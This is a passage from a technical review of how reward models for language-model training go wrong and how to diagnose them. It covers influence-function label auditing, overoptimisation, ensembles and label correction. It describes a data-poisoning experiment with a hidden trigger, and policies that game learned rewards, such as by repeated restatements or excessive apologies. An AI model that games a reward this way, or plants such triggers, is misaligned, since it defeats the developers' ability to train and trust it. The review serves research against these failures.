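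Length alone could also account for much of the 0.800 AUC. Every label flipped in that test favours the longer response, so flagging every label that favours the longer response would give an AUC of roughly 0.64 to 0.70 without a reward model, depending on how many of the original labels favoured the shorter response. Min and colleagues didn't include this rule among their baselines.

The choice of validation set largely determines which labels look harmful. When Min and colleagues used pairs in which annotators had preferred the longer response, the AUC fell to 0.202, meaning the flipped labels usually looked more helpful than the others. When they used 145 pairs from HelpSteer2 in which the shorter response was better, the AUC fell to 0.620. HelpSteer2 has more varied prompts and responses from a newer model. A team that borrows a validation set from another source may therefore lose most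 of the method's advantage. But the set can be small, since about 50 pairs from the right source were enough.

The next test used the original labels. Four people, two of whom co-wrote the paper, judged the 100 pairs that looked most harmful and 100 random pairs, without seeing the existing labels.

| Pairs | Judged mislabelled | Judged correct | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most harmful for length | 47 | 38 | 15 |
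| Random, length data | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Most harmful for sycophancy | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Random, sycophancy data | 33 | 59 | 8 |

In one flagged pair, the user asks whom to call when locked out of a car. The annotator chose a long response recommending an app for getting a jump-start over a short one suggesting the manufacturer's roadside assistance number. Labels flagged for length were wrong more than three times as often as randomly chosen labels, but 38 of the 100 were correct. In those 38 pairs the longer response was better, and training on the correct label still raised the model's loss on a validation set where shorter responses always win. A high influence score is therefore a reason to have someone check a label, but it does not prove the label is wrong.

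### An expert and a non-expert

Min and colleagues also tested whether influence scores could help correct a labeller's overall approach. They simulated two labellers, Alice and Bob, using HelpSteer2's human ratings of each response for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each labeller applies their own weights to the four ratings and picks the response with the higher total. Alice, the expert, gives verbosity a negative weight (−0.33), while Bob gives it a large positive one. Min and colleagues tried five versions of Bob's weights. Alice has time to label only 432 pairs, while Bob labels 8,218 and agrees with her standards on about 73% of them.

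The researchers trained a reward model on Bob's labels and used Alice's as the validation set. They split Bob's pairs at the median influence score, then fitted a linear classifier on the four ratings to separate the harmful half from the helpful half. They used the classifier's weights as Bob's new strategy. His agreement with Alice rose by 15.8 percentage points, and the reward model's accuracy rose by 2.2 points. Two methods based on the distance between responses' internal representations made Bob's labels worse.

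This setup favours the method because Alice and Bob see identical ratings and differ only in how they weight them. A real non-expert may fail to notice that an answer is wrong, and changing the weights would not fix that. The experiment still shows that influence scores can reveal a pattern across thousands of labels, even when the scores are too unreliable to identify any single label as wrong.

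### Other attribution methods

The simplest alternative, gradient similarity, leaves out the Hessian and takes the dot product of the training and validation gradients. TracIn sums these products over several training checkpoints, so it can detect a pair that mattered early on even if its gradient almost vanished once the model fitted it. TRAK compresses the gradients with random projections and treats the network as a linear model whose features are the compressed gradients.

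An example's Data Shapley value is the average amount it improves the model when added to many possible subsets of the other data. This helps with duplicates, whose effect can be missed by removing one example at a time. If either of two identical pairs is enough to teach a model a bias, removing one changes nothing, so each appears harmless, but Shapley values assign half of the blame to each. Computing exact Shapley values requires retraining on a huge number of subsets, which is impractical for large models.

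*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods on 45,000 photographs after randomly changing 20% of the labels. One was LiSSA, which approximates the effect of the inverse Hessian through repeated updates. Each method used 5,000 correctly labelled photographs for validation, with three measures of the classifier's performance on them: the loss, the raw score for the correct class, and the difference between that score and the highest score for a wrong class. The table shows how many of the 10% of photographs ranked most harmful were mislabelled.

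| Method | Using the loss | Using the correct class's score | Using the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 51% | 39% | 51% |
| TracIn | 54% | 83% | 70% |
| LiSSA | 65% | 49% | 78% |

Random selection found 20%. The choice of measure mattered as much as the choice of method, and the loss, the usual measure, was never clearly the best. For a reward model, the loss on a single pair depends only on the margin, so the loss and the margin would rank the training pairs identically. Over a whole validation set, the rankings can differ because the loss gives more weight to pairs the model gets wrong.

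The same researchers tested TRAK on an eight-billion-parameter language model. They planted training examples that taught the model to answer science questions wrongly when a trigger appeared in a particular context. TracIn ranked the planted examples with an average precision of 0.87 when it used the score for the target answer. TRAK reached 0.19 with the same measure, and random ranking 0.11. Removing the 10% of examples that TracIn ranked highest and retraining cut the trigger's success rate from 81% to about 5%. Attribution can therefore work well when a compact group of examples causes a distinctive error, which is easier to trace than a mild preference spread across thousands of labels.

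### Loss, margin and disagreement

A team can also look for wrong labels without a validation set. The simplest signal is the reward model's loss on each training pair. Ranking pairs by the margin in favour of the recorded label, or by the model's confidence in that label, produces the same list. The team can also train several reward models with different random seeds, or on different parts of the data, and flag the pairs on which the models disagree with each other or all contradict the label. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes a related signal, self-influence, which is an example's influence on its own loss.

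These signals suit random errors, because a randomly flipped label contradicts what the model has learned from similar pairs. They can fail if the model memorises the flipped label, so it is safer to score each pair with models trained on the others. Systematic errors are harder to find this way, since the model learns them too. In the one-parameter example, a label favouring the longer response has a loss of 0.36, and one favouring the shorter response has a loss of 1.20. If the labellers were wrong to prefer longer responses, ranking by loss would flag the three correct labels as the most likely errors. Min and colleagues' results fit this pattern. The reward model's confidence had an AUC of only 0.616 for detecting labels flipped to favour longer responses, and a related measure of its uncertainty had an AUC of 0.589.

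Low capacity causes a different problem, because a correctly labeled pair can have a high loss if the model can't tell which response is better. Suppose a dataset has 800 easy pairs and 200 hard pairs, and the worse response in each hard pair contains a subtle mistake. A tenth of the labels in each group are wrong. A detector flags every pair whose label differs from its prediction, and its predictions are always correct on the easy pairs.

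| Detector's choices on hard pairs | Pairs flagged | Flagged pairs that are mislabelled | Wrong labels missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Random | 180 | 90 | 10 |
| Always wrong | 260 | 80 | 20 |

The bottom row could describe a small model that prefers the longer response when that response hides the mistake. It flags all 180 correct labels on hard pairs and misses all 20 wrong ones. Deleting the flagged pairs would leave only wrong labels for hard pairs, so the small model's capacity error would cause a larger model trained on the remaining data to learn the wrong preference.

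Training more small models doesn't help if they share the same limit. Five of them might all contradict the same 180 labels, and the team could mistake this for strong evidence that the labels were wrong. If the models instead guess on hard pairs, they will disagree with each other whether or not the labels are right.

Repeating the exercise with a larger detector is more informative. If the larger detector no longer flags a pair, a likely reason is that the smaller one lacked capacity. Experts still need to check a sample of the pairs that only the smaller detector flagged and a sample of those that both flagged, since the larger detector may have learned the labellers' biases more accurately.

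### Reasons to doubt influence scores

The derivation assumes that training has found the single lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss, but deep networks have many low points, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. Damping makes the calculation possible but changes what the score measures. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) derives the proximal Bregman response function, which describes how a trained model changes when an example is reweighted and the model's outputs and parameters are kept close to their current values. According to *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), influence scores for neural networks approximate this local response and don't directly predict the effect of retraining without the example.

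*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial defence of influence functions. It shows, without assuming a bowl-shaped loss, that they can arise as the limit of a long training run. It also argues that researchers should predict a range of possible models, because training twice on identical data gives different results. In one example, removing a data point barely changed the average prediction but made predictions vary much more from run to run. Someone who compared one run with the point and one without it could easily misjudge its effect.

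*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) is more sceptical. The researchers trained chat models on a mixture of harmful and harmless examples and checked whether the training example ranked as most influential for a harmful response was itself harmful. When the mixture had equal numbers of each, DataInf was right 92.5% of the time. When only about 8% of the examples were harmful, it was right 7% of the time for a Llama model and 10% for a Mistral model, about as often as a random choice. A method that compared the models' internal representations of the examples was right at least 96% of the time.

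One of the paper's explanations is that the damping term λ can outweigh the Hessian H. If λ is large compared with H, then (H + λI)⁻¹ is close to I/λ, and the influence score is little more than gradient similarity. This fits the experiments, in which methods with and without the Hessian often performed similarly. The paper also argues that parameter changes don't correspond to changes in behaviour, because training on harmful examples and on harmless ones moved the parameters by about the same distance. This objection is weaker, since an influence score also depends on the direction in which the parameters move.

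Comparing representations may not work as well for label errors either. It finds examples on the same subject, but a preference pair contains the same text whichever way it is labelled. In the later experiment with mislabelled photographs, it found wrong labels barely more often than random selection (22% compared with 20%).

### Checking predictions against retraining

Retraining remains the best test of an attribution method, as *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) points out. To keep the cost down, researchers usually calculate a linear datamodeling score:

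1. Draw many random subsets of the training data.
2. For each subset, add up the influence of its examples to predict the model's output.
3. Train a model on each subset and record the actual output.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of the subsets.

*Better Hessians Matter* (2025) recommends training on each subset several times with different random seeds and averaging the results.

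In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) separated the prediction error that a better attribution method could remove from the error caused by randomness in training, which no attribution method can predict. They eliminated the random part by fixing the starting parameters and the order of the data, then calculated exact influence scores by differentiating through the entire training run. When they removed random 1% subsets from an image classifier's training data, the correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For a two-billion-parameter language model, the correlation was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing.

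Most of the earlier failures therefore seem to come from poor approximations and random variation between runs, rather than from the idea of reweighting examples. But *MAGIC*'s predictions are for one training run, and removing a random 1% subset is an easy test. Removing thousands of pairs that share a bias would change the model far more. In the one-parameter example, the summed influence scores predict that removing all seven pairs labelled in favour of the longer response would lower the validation loss by 0.70. Retraining on the other three would lower it by 1.20, to zero.

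In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether influential examples are related to the behaviour they supposedly explain. They trained small language models with and without the sentences that illustrate a grammatical rule or state a fact. For cases that only the model trained with those sentences got right, they checked whether influence scores identified the sentences. Among the ten most influential sentences, the share that illustrated the rule was up to 86% for one grammatical rule and 30% for another. For facts, the share was at most 35%. Gradient similarity did worst, and a method with a more detailed approximation of the Hessian was the most consistent.

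Many of the other influential sentences were indirectly relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn to write "the boy hurt himself". Similarly, the pairs that contribute most to a reward model's sycophancy may not look sycophantic, so a reviewer could be wrong to dismiss them as false alarms.

Researchers have done less retraining of reward models. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, trained a one-billion-parameter model on about 8,500 pairs of short summaries. Removing the 10% of pairs with the most harmful scores raised accuracy by 1.5%, which was not statistically significant on 1,000 test pairs. Gradient similarity did about as well as random removal at finding harmful pairs, but better at finding helpful ones. Removing the 30% it ranked most helpful reduced accuracy to chance, while removing the 30% with the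 most helpful influence scores left accuracy at about 56%. The study also left out the texts being summarized, so the model couldn't check whether a summary was accurate, and pruning could not have fixed that.

### When there is no group to remove

If wrong labels caused an error, removing or correcting the responsible pairs should repair it. If the model lacks capacity, no group of pairs should have this effect. Suppose all ten labels in the one-parameter example are correct, so the longer response is better in seven pairs and worse in three. The model can respond only to length, and it gets those three wrong.

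If the validation set contained only pairs like those three, the seven correct labels would again score +1.00. Removing those seven pairs would fix the error on the three but cause new errors on pairs like the seven. If the validation set has the same 70:30 mixture as the training data, the validation gradient is 0.7 × (−0.3) + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0, so every influence score is zero. The model is already at the best compromise, and no small change in the weights of the training pairs would improve it.

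Now suppose that the labels are wrong and experts prefer the shorter response in 60% of the validation pairs. The validation gradient is 0.30, and each label favouring the longer response has an influence score of +0.43, so giving those labels less weight would help overall. A search for harmful pairs therefore needs a validation set that represents all the pairs the model should handle, not only the ones it gets wrong. With real data, chance differences between the training and validation samples would keep the scores from being exactly zero even if limited capacity were the only problem.

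If removing a group of training pairs repairs the error without causing others, that is strong evidence that the training data was at fault. Failing to find such a group is much weaker evidence of a capacity limit. There are about 10³⁵ ways to choose ten pairs from 15,000, so no team can try them all, and influence scores don't reliably show which groups to try. Redundancy makes the search harder. If 500 pairs produce the same bias and any 50 of them would be enough to produce it, removing the 100 with the highest scores will change very little.

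Sindlinger and colleagues showed how persistent this redundancy can be by removing every sentence that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as a country and its capital, and many that mentioned only one part. The model's accuracy on those facts fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. Most of its correct answers evidently came from other sentences or from general patterns the model had learned.

Even when capacity isn't the cause, an error may have no source that can be removed from the training data. Wu's models learned a length preference from randomly flipped labels, and no particular pairs caused it. A bias may also come from pretraining, and removing pairs can't make up for a shortage of data or fill a coverage gap.

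Adding pairs is therefore often a better test of capacity than removing them. A team can write correct pairs of the kind the model gets wrong, train the same model on them, and test it on new pairs of that kind, much as Bharadwaj and colleagues did for jargon and vagueness. If the model keeps failing as more pairs are added, and a larger model succeeds with the same pairs, the team has evidence for a capacity limit that doesn't depend on having failed to find training pairs that caused the errors.

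## Does the diagnosis hold when a policy is optimised against the reward model?

Most of the tests so far use held-out pairs from the same source as the training pairs, so they measure how a reward model errs on that kind of response. Optimisation shifts the policy towards whatever responses score highest, including those that score highly by mistake. Some of these may be unlike anything in the training pairs. A gap in the training data's coverage that hardly mattered on held-out pairs can then cause most of the damage, even if the earlier diagnosis of capacity or labels was correct.

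### How a rare error takes over

Suppose one response in 1,000 has an unusual flaw, such as repeating itself dozens of times. The training pairs contain no examples of this flaw, and the reward model scores such responses above all others, although their true quality is two standard deviations below average. The model ranks all other responses perfectly, and their quality follows a bell curve.

Only about one random pair in 500 contains an odd response, so this error lowers pair accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. A test set of 2,000 pairs would include about four such pairs. But best-of-N sampling picks an odd response whenever at least one appears among the N samples, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999^N.

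| N | Chance of picking an odd response | Average true quality of the pick, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.00 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.71 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.08 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −0.07 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | −2.00 |

At N = 1,000, a reward model that ranks at least 99.8% of pairs correctly does no better than a random choice.

Reinforcement learning can magnify errors even more. Developers often penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point. If the penalty has strength λ, the ideal policy multiplies each response's original probability by e^(score/λ) and rescales the results to sum to one. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore treats evaluation on the optimised policy as evaluation on the original responses with exponential weights. If the odd responses score one point above all the others and λ is 0.1, their share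 rises from 0.1% to 96%.

The same formula applies to biases that come from labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use it to trace how labeller bias changes the odds of one response against another. If labellers choose the longer of two otherwise equal responses 60% of the time, the margin is 0.41, and at λ = 0.1 the odds of the longer response increase 58-fold.

Real training may stop well short of this ideal. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses policy gradient methods, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models. Each response affects the update in proportion to its current probability, so an improbable response has little effect however high its score. The researchers prove that, for a limited time, errors confined to such responses barely change the policy. The proof covers a simplified policy with one prompt, and for longer training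 it holds only if the responses start with exponentially smaller probabilities. Training can also make a rare response more likely by rewarding similar, more common ones. Still, very rare errors are probably more dangerous in best-of-N sampling with a large N than in a short training run.

### High test accuracy and poor policies

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) provided early evidence from simulated robots. The robots had to reach a target, feed a person with a spoon or scratch a person's itch. For each task, the researchers recorded 324 movements by mixing random actions into those of an expert policy, and used a known reward function to label all 52,326 possible pairs. They trained a small neural network on these labels, then trained a policy to maximise the network's score.

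| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Policy's success rate, learned reward | Policy's success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards scored these policies above the far better ones trained on the true reward, so weak optimisation didn't cause the failures. In the reaching task, the robot arm spun very fast because speed correlated slightly with reward in the training data. In the feeding task, most recorded movements approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward moving the spoon further in that direction, even past the mouth and behind the person's head. The labels were correct, but the data contained too few movements that overshot the mouth.

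Adding more pairs of the same kind, from 780 to 52,326, raised the success rate from 5.7% to 60.3% in feeding, but only from 4.0% to 10.0% in reaching. The larger dataset was less varied than its size suggests, because all of its pairs came from the same 324 movements.

Tien and colleagues then simulated imperfect labellers by drawing labels from Bradley–Terry probabilities, which made fewer than 3% of the labels wrong. Test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels, but the policies were far worse. Adding more noisy pairs seemed to make the policies worse still.

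The researchers also measured how far each learned reward was from the true one, using a distance that is zero when two reward functions are equivalent. They computed this distance on movements like those in the training data and on movements from policy training.

| Comparison | Reward model | Distance on training movements | Distance on policy movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Perfect labels | 0.165 | 0.130 |
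| Labels | Noisy labels | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| Size | Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Size | Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |

Noisy labels and a larger network both appear to improve the reward model on the training movements but harm it on the policy's movements. Random label errors tend to average out where the model has many similar examples, but the results suggest that these errors can do more harm where it has to extrapolate. Larger networks led to steadily better policies only in feeding with the largest dataset.

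In the scratching task, more data, larger networks, perfect labels and removing irrelevant inputs all failed to produce a good policy. Performance improved sharply when the researchers gave the network an extra input showing whether a scratch had occurred. The network's existing inputs already contained enough information to determine this, but it hadn't learned to do so. Comparing network sizes alone would not have revealed this failure to learn.

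Language models have since shown similar failures. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that gave high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy produced more and more such responses until training collapsed. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), a policy trained against a fixed, learned scorer began to restate its answers. The average number of restatements per response rose from 1.8 to 67.9, while accuracy on held-out problems fell. Ordinary preference data probably contains few responses with that many restatements.

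### Overoptimisation without label error

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, removed label error from their experiment. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to score pairs of responses, and always labelled the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these pairs, then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

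The gold score rose at first and then fell, even though the proxy's score kept rising. This pattern is known as overoptimisation. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved from its starting point. The gain in gold score closely followed

- d(α − βd) for best-of-N sampling
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

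For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at a distance of d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β). If α stays the same, halving β doubles both the distance and the gain. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so policies could be optimised further against them before the gold score began to fall.

Overoptimisation can therefore happen without wrong labels. But the experiment doesn't show which other cause is responsible, because the proxies were smaller than the gold model, had limited data and trained only on responses from policies that had not yet been optimised against them. Gao and colleagues mainly blame responses outside the training distribution. If a proxy's score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would rise by a fixed fraction of any rise in the proxy's score. That fraction would be 80% if the noise had a quarter of the gold score's variance. The gold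 score would never fall as the proxy's score rose, so a fall suggests that the errors are concentrated among the highest-scoring responses, as in the best-of-N example.

Some of the results suggest estimation error. Making four passes over the same pairs instead of one didn't change the gold score, but making one pass over four times as many pairs raised it substantially. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* recommends letting the KL divergence grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

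Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any difference between the labels and what people want. As in Wu's best-of-N test, the gold model can't reveal mistakes it learned from its own labellers. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) extended the work to methods such as DPO in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* and found a similar rise and fall.

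### Adding noise and combining models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment with open models and reversed 25% of the labels. They found overoptimisation difficult to observe in best-of-N sampling with correct labels, even with N as high as 12,500, and the noisy labels made it easier to see.

They also trained groups of five reward models, called ensembles, on identical data with different random seeds. They combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With noisy labels, best-of-N sampling still overoptimised the average but not the two more cautious combinations. Compared with a single model, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 75% with noisy labels and up to about 30% with correct ones. In reinforcement learning, the cautious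 combinations also needed a small KL penalty to prevent overoptimisation. A single model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

Ensembles can help with diagnosis too. The five models have the same size and the same labels, so where they disagree, the data probably doesn't determine the score, which suggests estimation error or a coverage gap. Models that share a capacity limit or a bias from the labels tend to be wrong together, so combining their scores won't help much. Coste and colleagues' label errors were random, so the experiment doesn't test the case of biased labels.

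Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same validation loss withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size or amount of data. But among Coste and colleagues' individual reward models, the one with the highest validation loss didn't overoptimise, while some with lower losses did. The differences in loss were small, though, so loss may still separate good reward models from much worse ones.

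### Does accuracy predict the policy's quality?

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, flipping a different share of the labels for each. They treated each model in turn as the gold model and the other nine as proxies. The Spearman correlation between a proxy's accuracy on RewardBench and the quality of the policy optimised against it was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

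Proxies with similar accuracy could produce different policies. Gold scores hardly fell under best-of-N sampling when the gold model was the one trained on unflipped labels. When the model trained with 15% of labels flipped was used as the gold model instead, gold scores fell noticeably for nearly every proxy, including some about as accurate as proxies in the first case.

If a proxy's only flaw were independent Gaussian noise in its scores, its accuracy A would determine what share of the improvement in those scores was real. That share would be sin²(π(A − ½)), which is 10% at 60% accuracy, 50% at 75% and 90% at 90%. Wen and colleagues calculated this curve numerically and found that some of their best-of-N results were far from it.

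Their ten models differed mainly in how many random flips their labels contained, so the correlations may not apply to models that differ in size or in systematic bias. Later studies found weaker correlations. In *R-Align* (2026), the correlation between accuracy on one benchmark and performance after RLHF was 0.37, but the reward models' accuracies were all between 73% and 76%, which makes a low correlation more likely. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO on its own benchmark, and at most 0.14 on two others. These figures appear to come from six reward models, so they are very imprecise.

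One reason for the weak relationship is that accuracy counts every wrongly ranked pair equally. Shang and colleagues show that some errors do no harm, such as giving an already low-scoring bad response an even lower score. Others can help. Training can get stuck for a long time on a mediocre response that is much more common than an excellent one, and scoring the mediocre response too low prevents this. When they adjusted accuracy for how harmful each error was likely to be, it usually predicted the policy's performance better, but the correlation was still sometimes weak.

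An expert audit of held-out pairs has the same limitation. It might find that label errors cause most of the reward model's mistakes, while a few mistakes with another cause do most of the damage to the policy.

### Testing on the policy's own responses

A team can check whether its diagnosis still holds by repeating the tests on responses from the optimised policy.

1. Optimise a policy against the reward model and save it at several stages. For best-of-N, save the responses chosen at several values of N.
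2. Generate responses to new prompts. Pair some of them with each other and some with responses from the starting policy.
3. Ask experts to label the pairs without showing them the scores or which policy wrote each response.
4. Ask the original annotators, or people like them, to label the same pairs.
5. Score the pairs with reward models of several sizes, trained on the original labels and on corrected ones.

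Testing a reward model on responses sampled from the policy before optimisation isn't enough. When Wen and colleagues built test pairs from these responses, the correlation between the reward model's accuracy and policy quality rose slightly for PPO, from 0.61 to 0.65, but fell for best-of-N, from 0.75 to 0.64. For PPO, accuracy was most informative when the better response in each pair ranked near the top by gold score. Optimised policies are more likely to produce such responses.

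The annotators' labels help separate label error from the other causes. If annotators also prefer the responses that the reward model overrates, more of their labels won't fix the problem. If they agree with the experts, the original labelling process would probably have labelled these pairs correctly if it had included them.

The size comparison needs a control: a model of the original size, retrained with a different seed. Optimisation selects responses that the original reward model overrates, so almost any other model will look better on them. Suppose the original model ranks 45% of the policy's response pairs correctly and a larger one ranks 62% correctly. If the retrained model gets 60%, only two of the 17 points can be credited to size. A fairer test optimises a separate policy against each reward model and tests every reward model on responses from all the policies.

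When responses have checkable answers, a team can do much of this without experts. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compared its reward with an answer key on all 25,600 responses from each training run. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps, so in this case the reward remained reliable as the policy changed. But averages can hide problems. In *Unlocking the Critic*, the average score stayed within 0.075 of the share of training problems solved, even as the restatements became more common and held-out accuracy fell. It is therefore worth reading samples of the responses and checking the scores separately for each new kind of response.

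### Confirming a coverage gap

Adding correct pairs of the new kind while keeping the model's size fixed, as in the earlier test for capacity limits, can also reveal a coverage gap. For comparison, the team should train a version with the same number of extra pairs of the old kind, since any additional data might help. Suppose the results on the policy's pairs are as follows (the numbers are invented):

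| Training data | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 48% | 52% |
| Original pairs and 2,000 more of the same kind | 49% | 53% |
| Original pairs and 2,000 correct pairs of the new kind | 72% | 74% |

This pattern points to a coverage gap, because adding the new kind of pair corrects most of the errors, while using a larger model or adding more of the old pairs helps little. If the new pairs had helped only the larger model, the smaller one would probably lack capacity. If more of the old pairs had helped as much as the new ones, the problem would be estimation error.

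Correct new labels can also outweigh wrong old ones, so a successful repair doesn't rule out label error. The team should search the original training pairs for the new kind of response. For the reward model that overrated apologies, finding hundreds of pairs in which annotators wrongly preferred an apology would suggest a label problem. Correcting those labels, without adding any pairs, should reduce the error. If the training data contained almost no apologies, a coverage gap would be more likely.

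Filling one gap may not be enough, because further optimisation can lead the policy to another. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of labelling the latest policy's responses with a gold model and retraining the reward model. Overoptimisation tended to decrease, but most of the gains came in the first three rounds and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Gao and colleagues had predicted diminishing returns of this kind. In their formula, dividing the same amount of optimisation into k rounds adds βd log k to the gold score, so the second round adds 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd.

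Wolf and colleagues got by far the best results by combining the pairs from every round, which also gave the reward model more data each time. This worked better than sampling from all the rounds to keep the dataset the same size, so some of the improvement may have come from the amount of data and not from the new kinds of response.

Adding fresh labels doesn't always fix the problem. Tien and colleagues ran 50 rounds in which they added ten movements from the latest policy, labelled them correctly and continued training the reward model. Its test error stayed very low, but the policy still performed poorly. This could mean that the network lacked capacity, that ten movements per round were too few, or that continued training didn't undo what the network had already learned. Training new networks of several sizes from scratch on all the collected labels would help separate these explanations.

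## Which repair follows from each diagnosis?

The most direct way to choose between a larger reward model and better labels is to try both, separately and together. A team trains a small model and a large one on its original labels, then trains both again on corrected labels for the same pairs. It compares the four models on pairs that experts have labelled. Suppose the error rates are as follows (the numbers are invented):

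| | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 28% | 22% |
| Large model | 24% | 12% |

Replacing the small model with the large one removes 4 points of error if the labels stay the same, and correcting the labels removes 6 if the model stays the same. Making both changes removes 16 points, more than the 10 their separate effects add up to, because the large model can learn distinctions that only the corrected labels contain.

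As with the error floors of learning curves, the share of the 16 points credited to size depends on the order of the changes. Size gets 4 points if the team changes it before the labels and 10 if the team changes it afterwards. A common convention is to average the two orders, which gives 7 points to size and 9 to labels. This is the Shapley value again, applied to repairs instead of training examples. A claim that "labels caused 56% of the errors" would depend on a convention like this one, and it would ignore the 12% error that neither repair removed.

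A team deciding what to do next needs to know how much each repair would improve its current setup and what it would cost, rather than these shares. For a team with the small model and the original labels, correcting the labels gains more than switching to a larger model. The team also pays for the labels only once, while a larger model costs more every time it scores a response.

All four models should train on the same number of pairs. If experts discard a fifth of the pairs because neither response is better, the models with original labels should also train on only the remaining four fifths. The team also needs several training runs per model because results differ between runs. Even before counting those differences, the 6-point gap between the two effects of model size would have a standard error of about 1.8 points with a separate test set of 2,000 pairs for each model.

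### When the labelling method creates the errors

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports results that amount to a crossed experiment. The paper studies process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole response. Having people label every step is expensive, so developers often label steps by Monte Carlo estimation instead. A language model continues the solution from a step several times, and the step counts as correct if at least one continuation reaches the right final answer.

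This method produces wrong labels even when it works as designed. Suppose a step contains a mistake, but the language model corrects it in 20% of continuations. With eight continuations, the number Xie and colleagues used, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%, so the wrong step will probably get a "correct" label. Sampling more continuations makes this more likely. The opposite error happens on hard problems. If a step is correct but each continuation has only a 10% chance of finishing the problem, all eight fail 43% of the time, and the step gets an "incorrect" label. When the researchers compared the method with human step labels, it was right only 61–67% of the time across seven language models, and larger models did no better.

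They corrected the labels in two ways. In the first, a language model checked whether each successful continuation had fixed a mistake in the step. If so, that continuation no longer counted as a success. In the second, they trained a process reward model, replaced any label that differed sharply from the model's score with that score, and retrained, for three rounds. The table gives average F1 scores, which combine accuracy on flawed and on correct solutions, for models trained on 128,000 solutions.

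| Labels | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo estimation | 26.0 | 30.4 |
| After the check for fixed mistakes | 32.4 | 44.3 |
| After three more rounds of revision | 39.0 | 57.4 |

The larger model was 4.4 points better with the original labels, 11.9 points better after the first correction and 18.4 points better after both corrections. A team that had tried a larger model before correcting the labels might have concluded that model size hardly mattered. Some of the published F1 scores don't quite match the accuracies beside them, but recalculating them gives the same pattern.

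Most of the improvement was in finding mistakes. On grade-school problems, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on flawed solutions rose from 33% to 66%, while its accuracy on correct ones rose only from 93% to 95%. In one solution, a step treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. The model trained on the original labels scored this step 88.9 out of 100, and the model trained on the fully corrected labels scored it 35.8.

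The rounds of revision treat a label as probably wrong when the model sharply disagrees with it. This is riskier with a weak model, and revision did help the smaller model less (6.6 points, compared with 13.1). Revision also involved extra training, so a fair test would train another model for the same number of rounds with unchanged labels.

The balance between the repairs changes when the models choose the best of eight solutions. With a 14-billion-parameter language model writing the solutions, the final answers were correct this often:

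| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 70.8% | 71.5% |
| Fully corrected labels | 74.8% | 75.9% |

Increasing model size now adds about one point, and correcting the labels adds about four. With the original labels, using the reward model to choose among eight solutions was less accurate than taking the language model's single default answer, which was right 72.7% of the time. Taking the most common of the eight final answers was right 75.8% of the time, so a team might not need a process reward model. If it does use one for this task, the small model with corrected labels would be a sensible choice.

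### What improved Skywork-Reward-V2?

The Skywork-Reward-V2 models are the best-known example of repairing reward models through their data. Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. The first stage of their curation ran for eight rounds:

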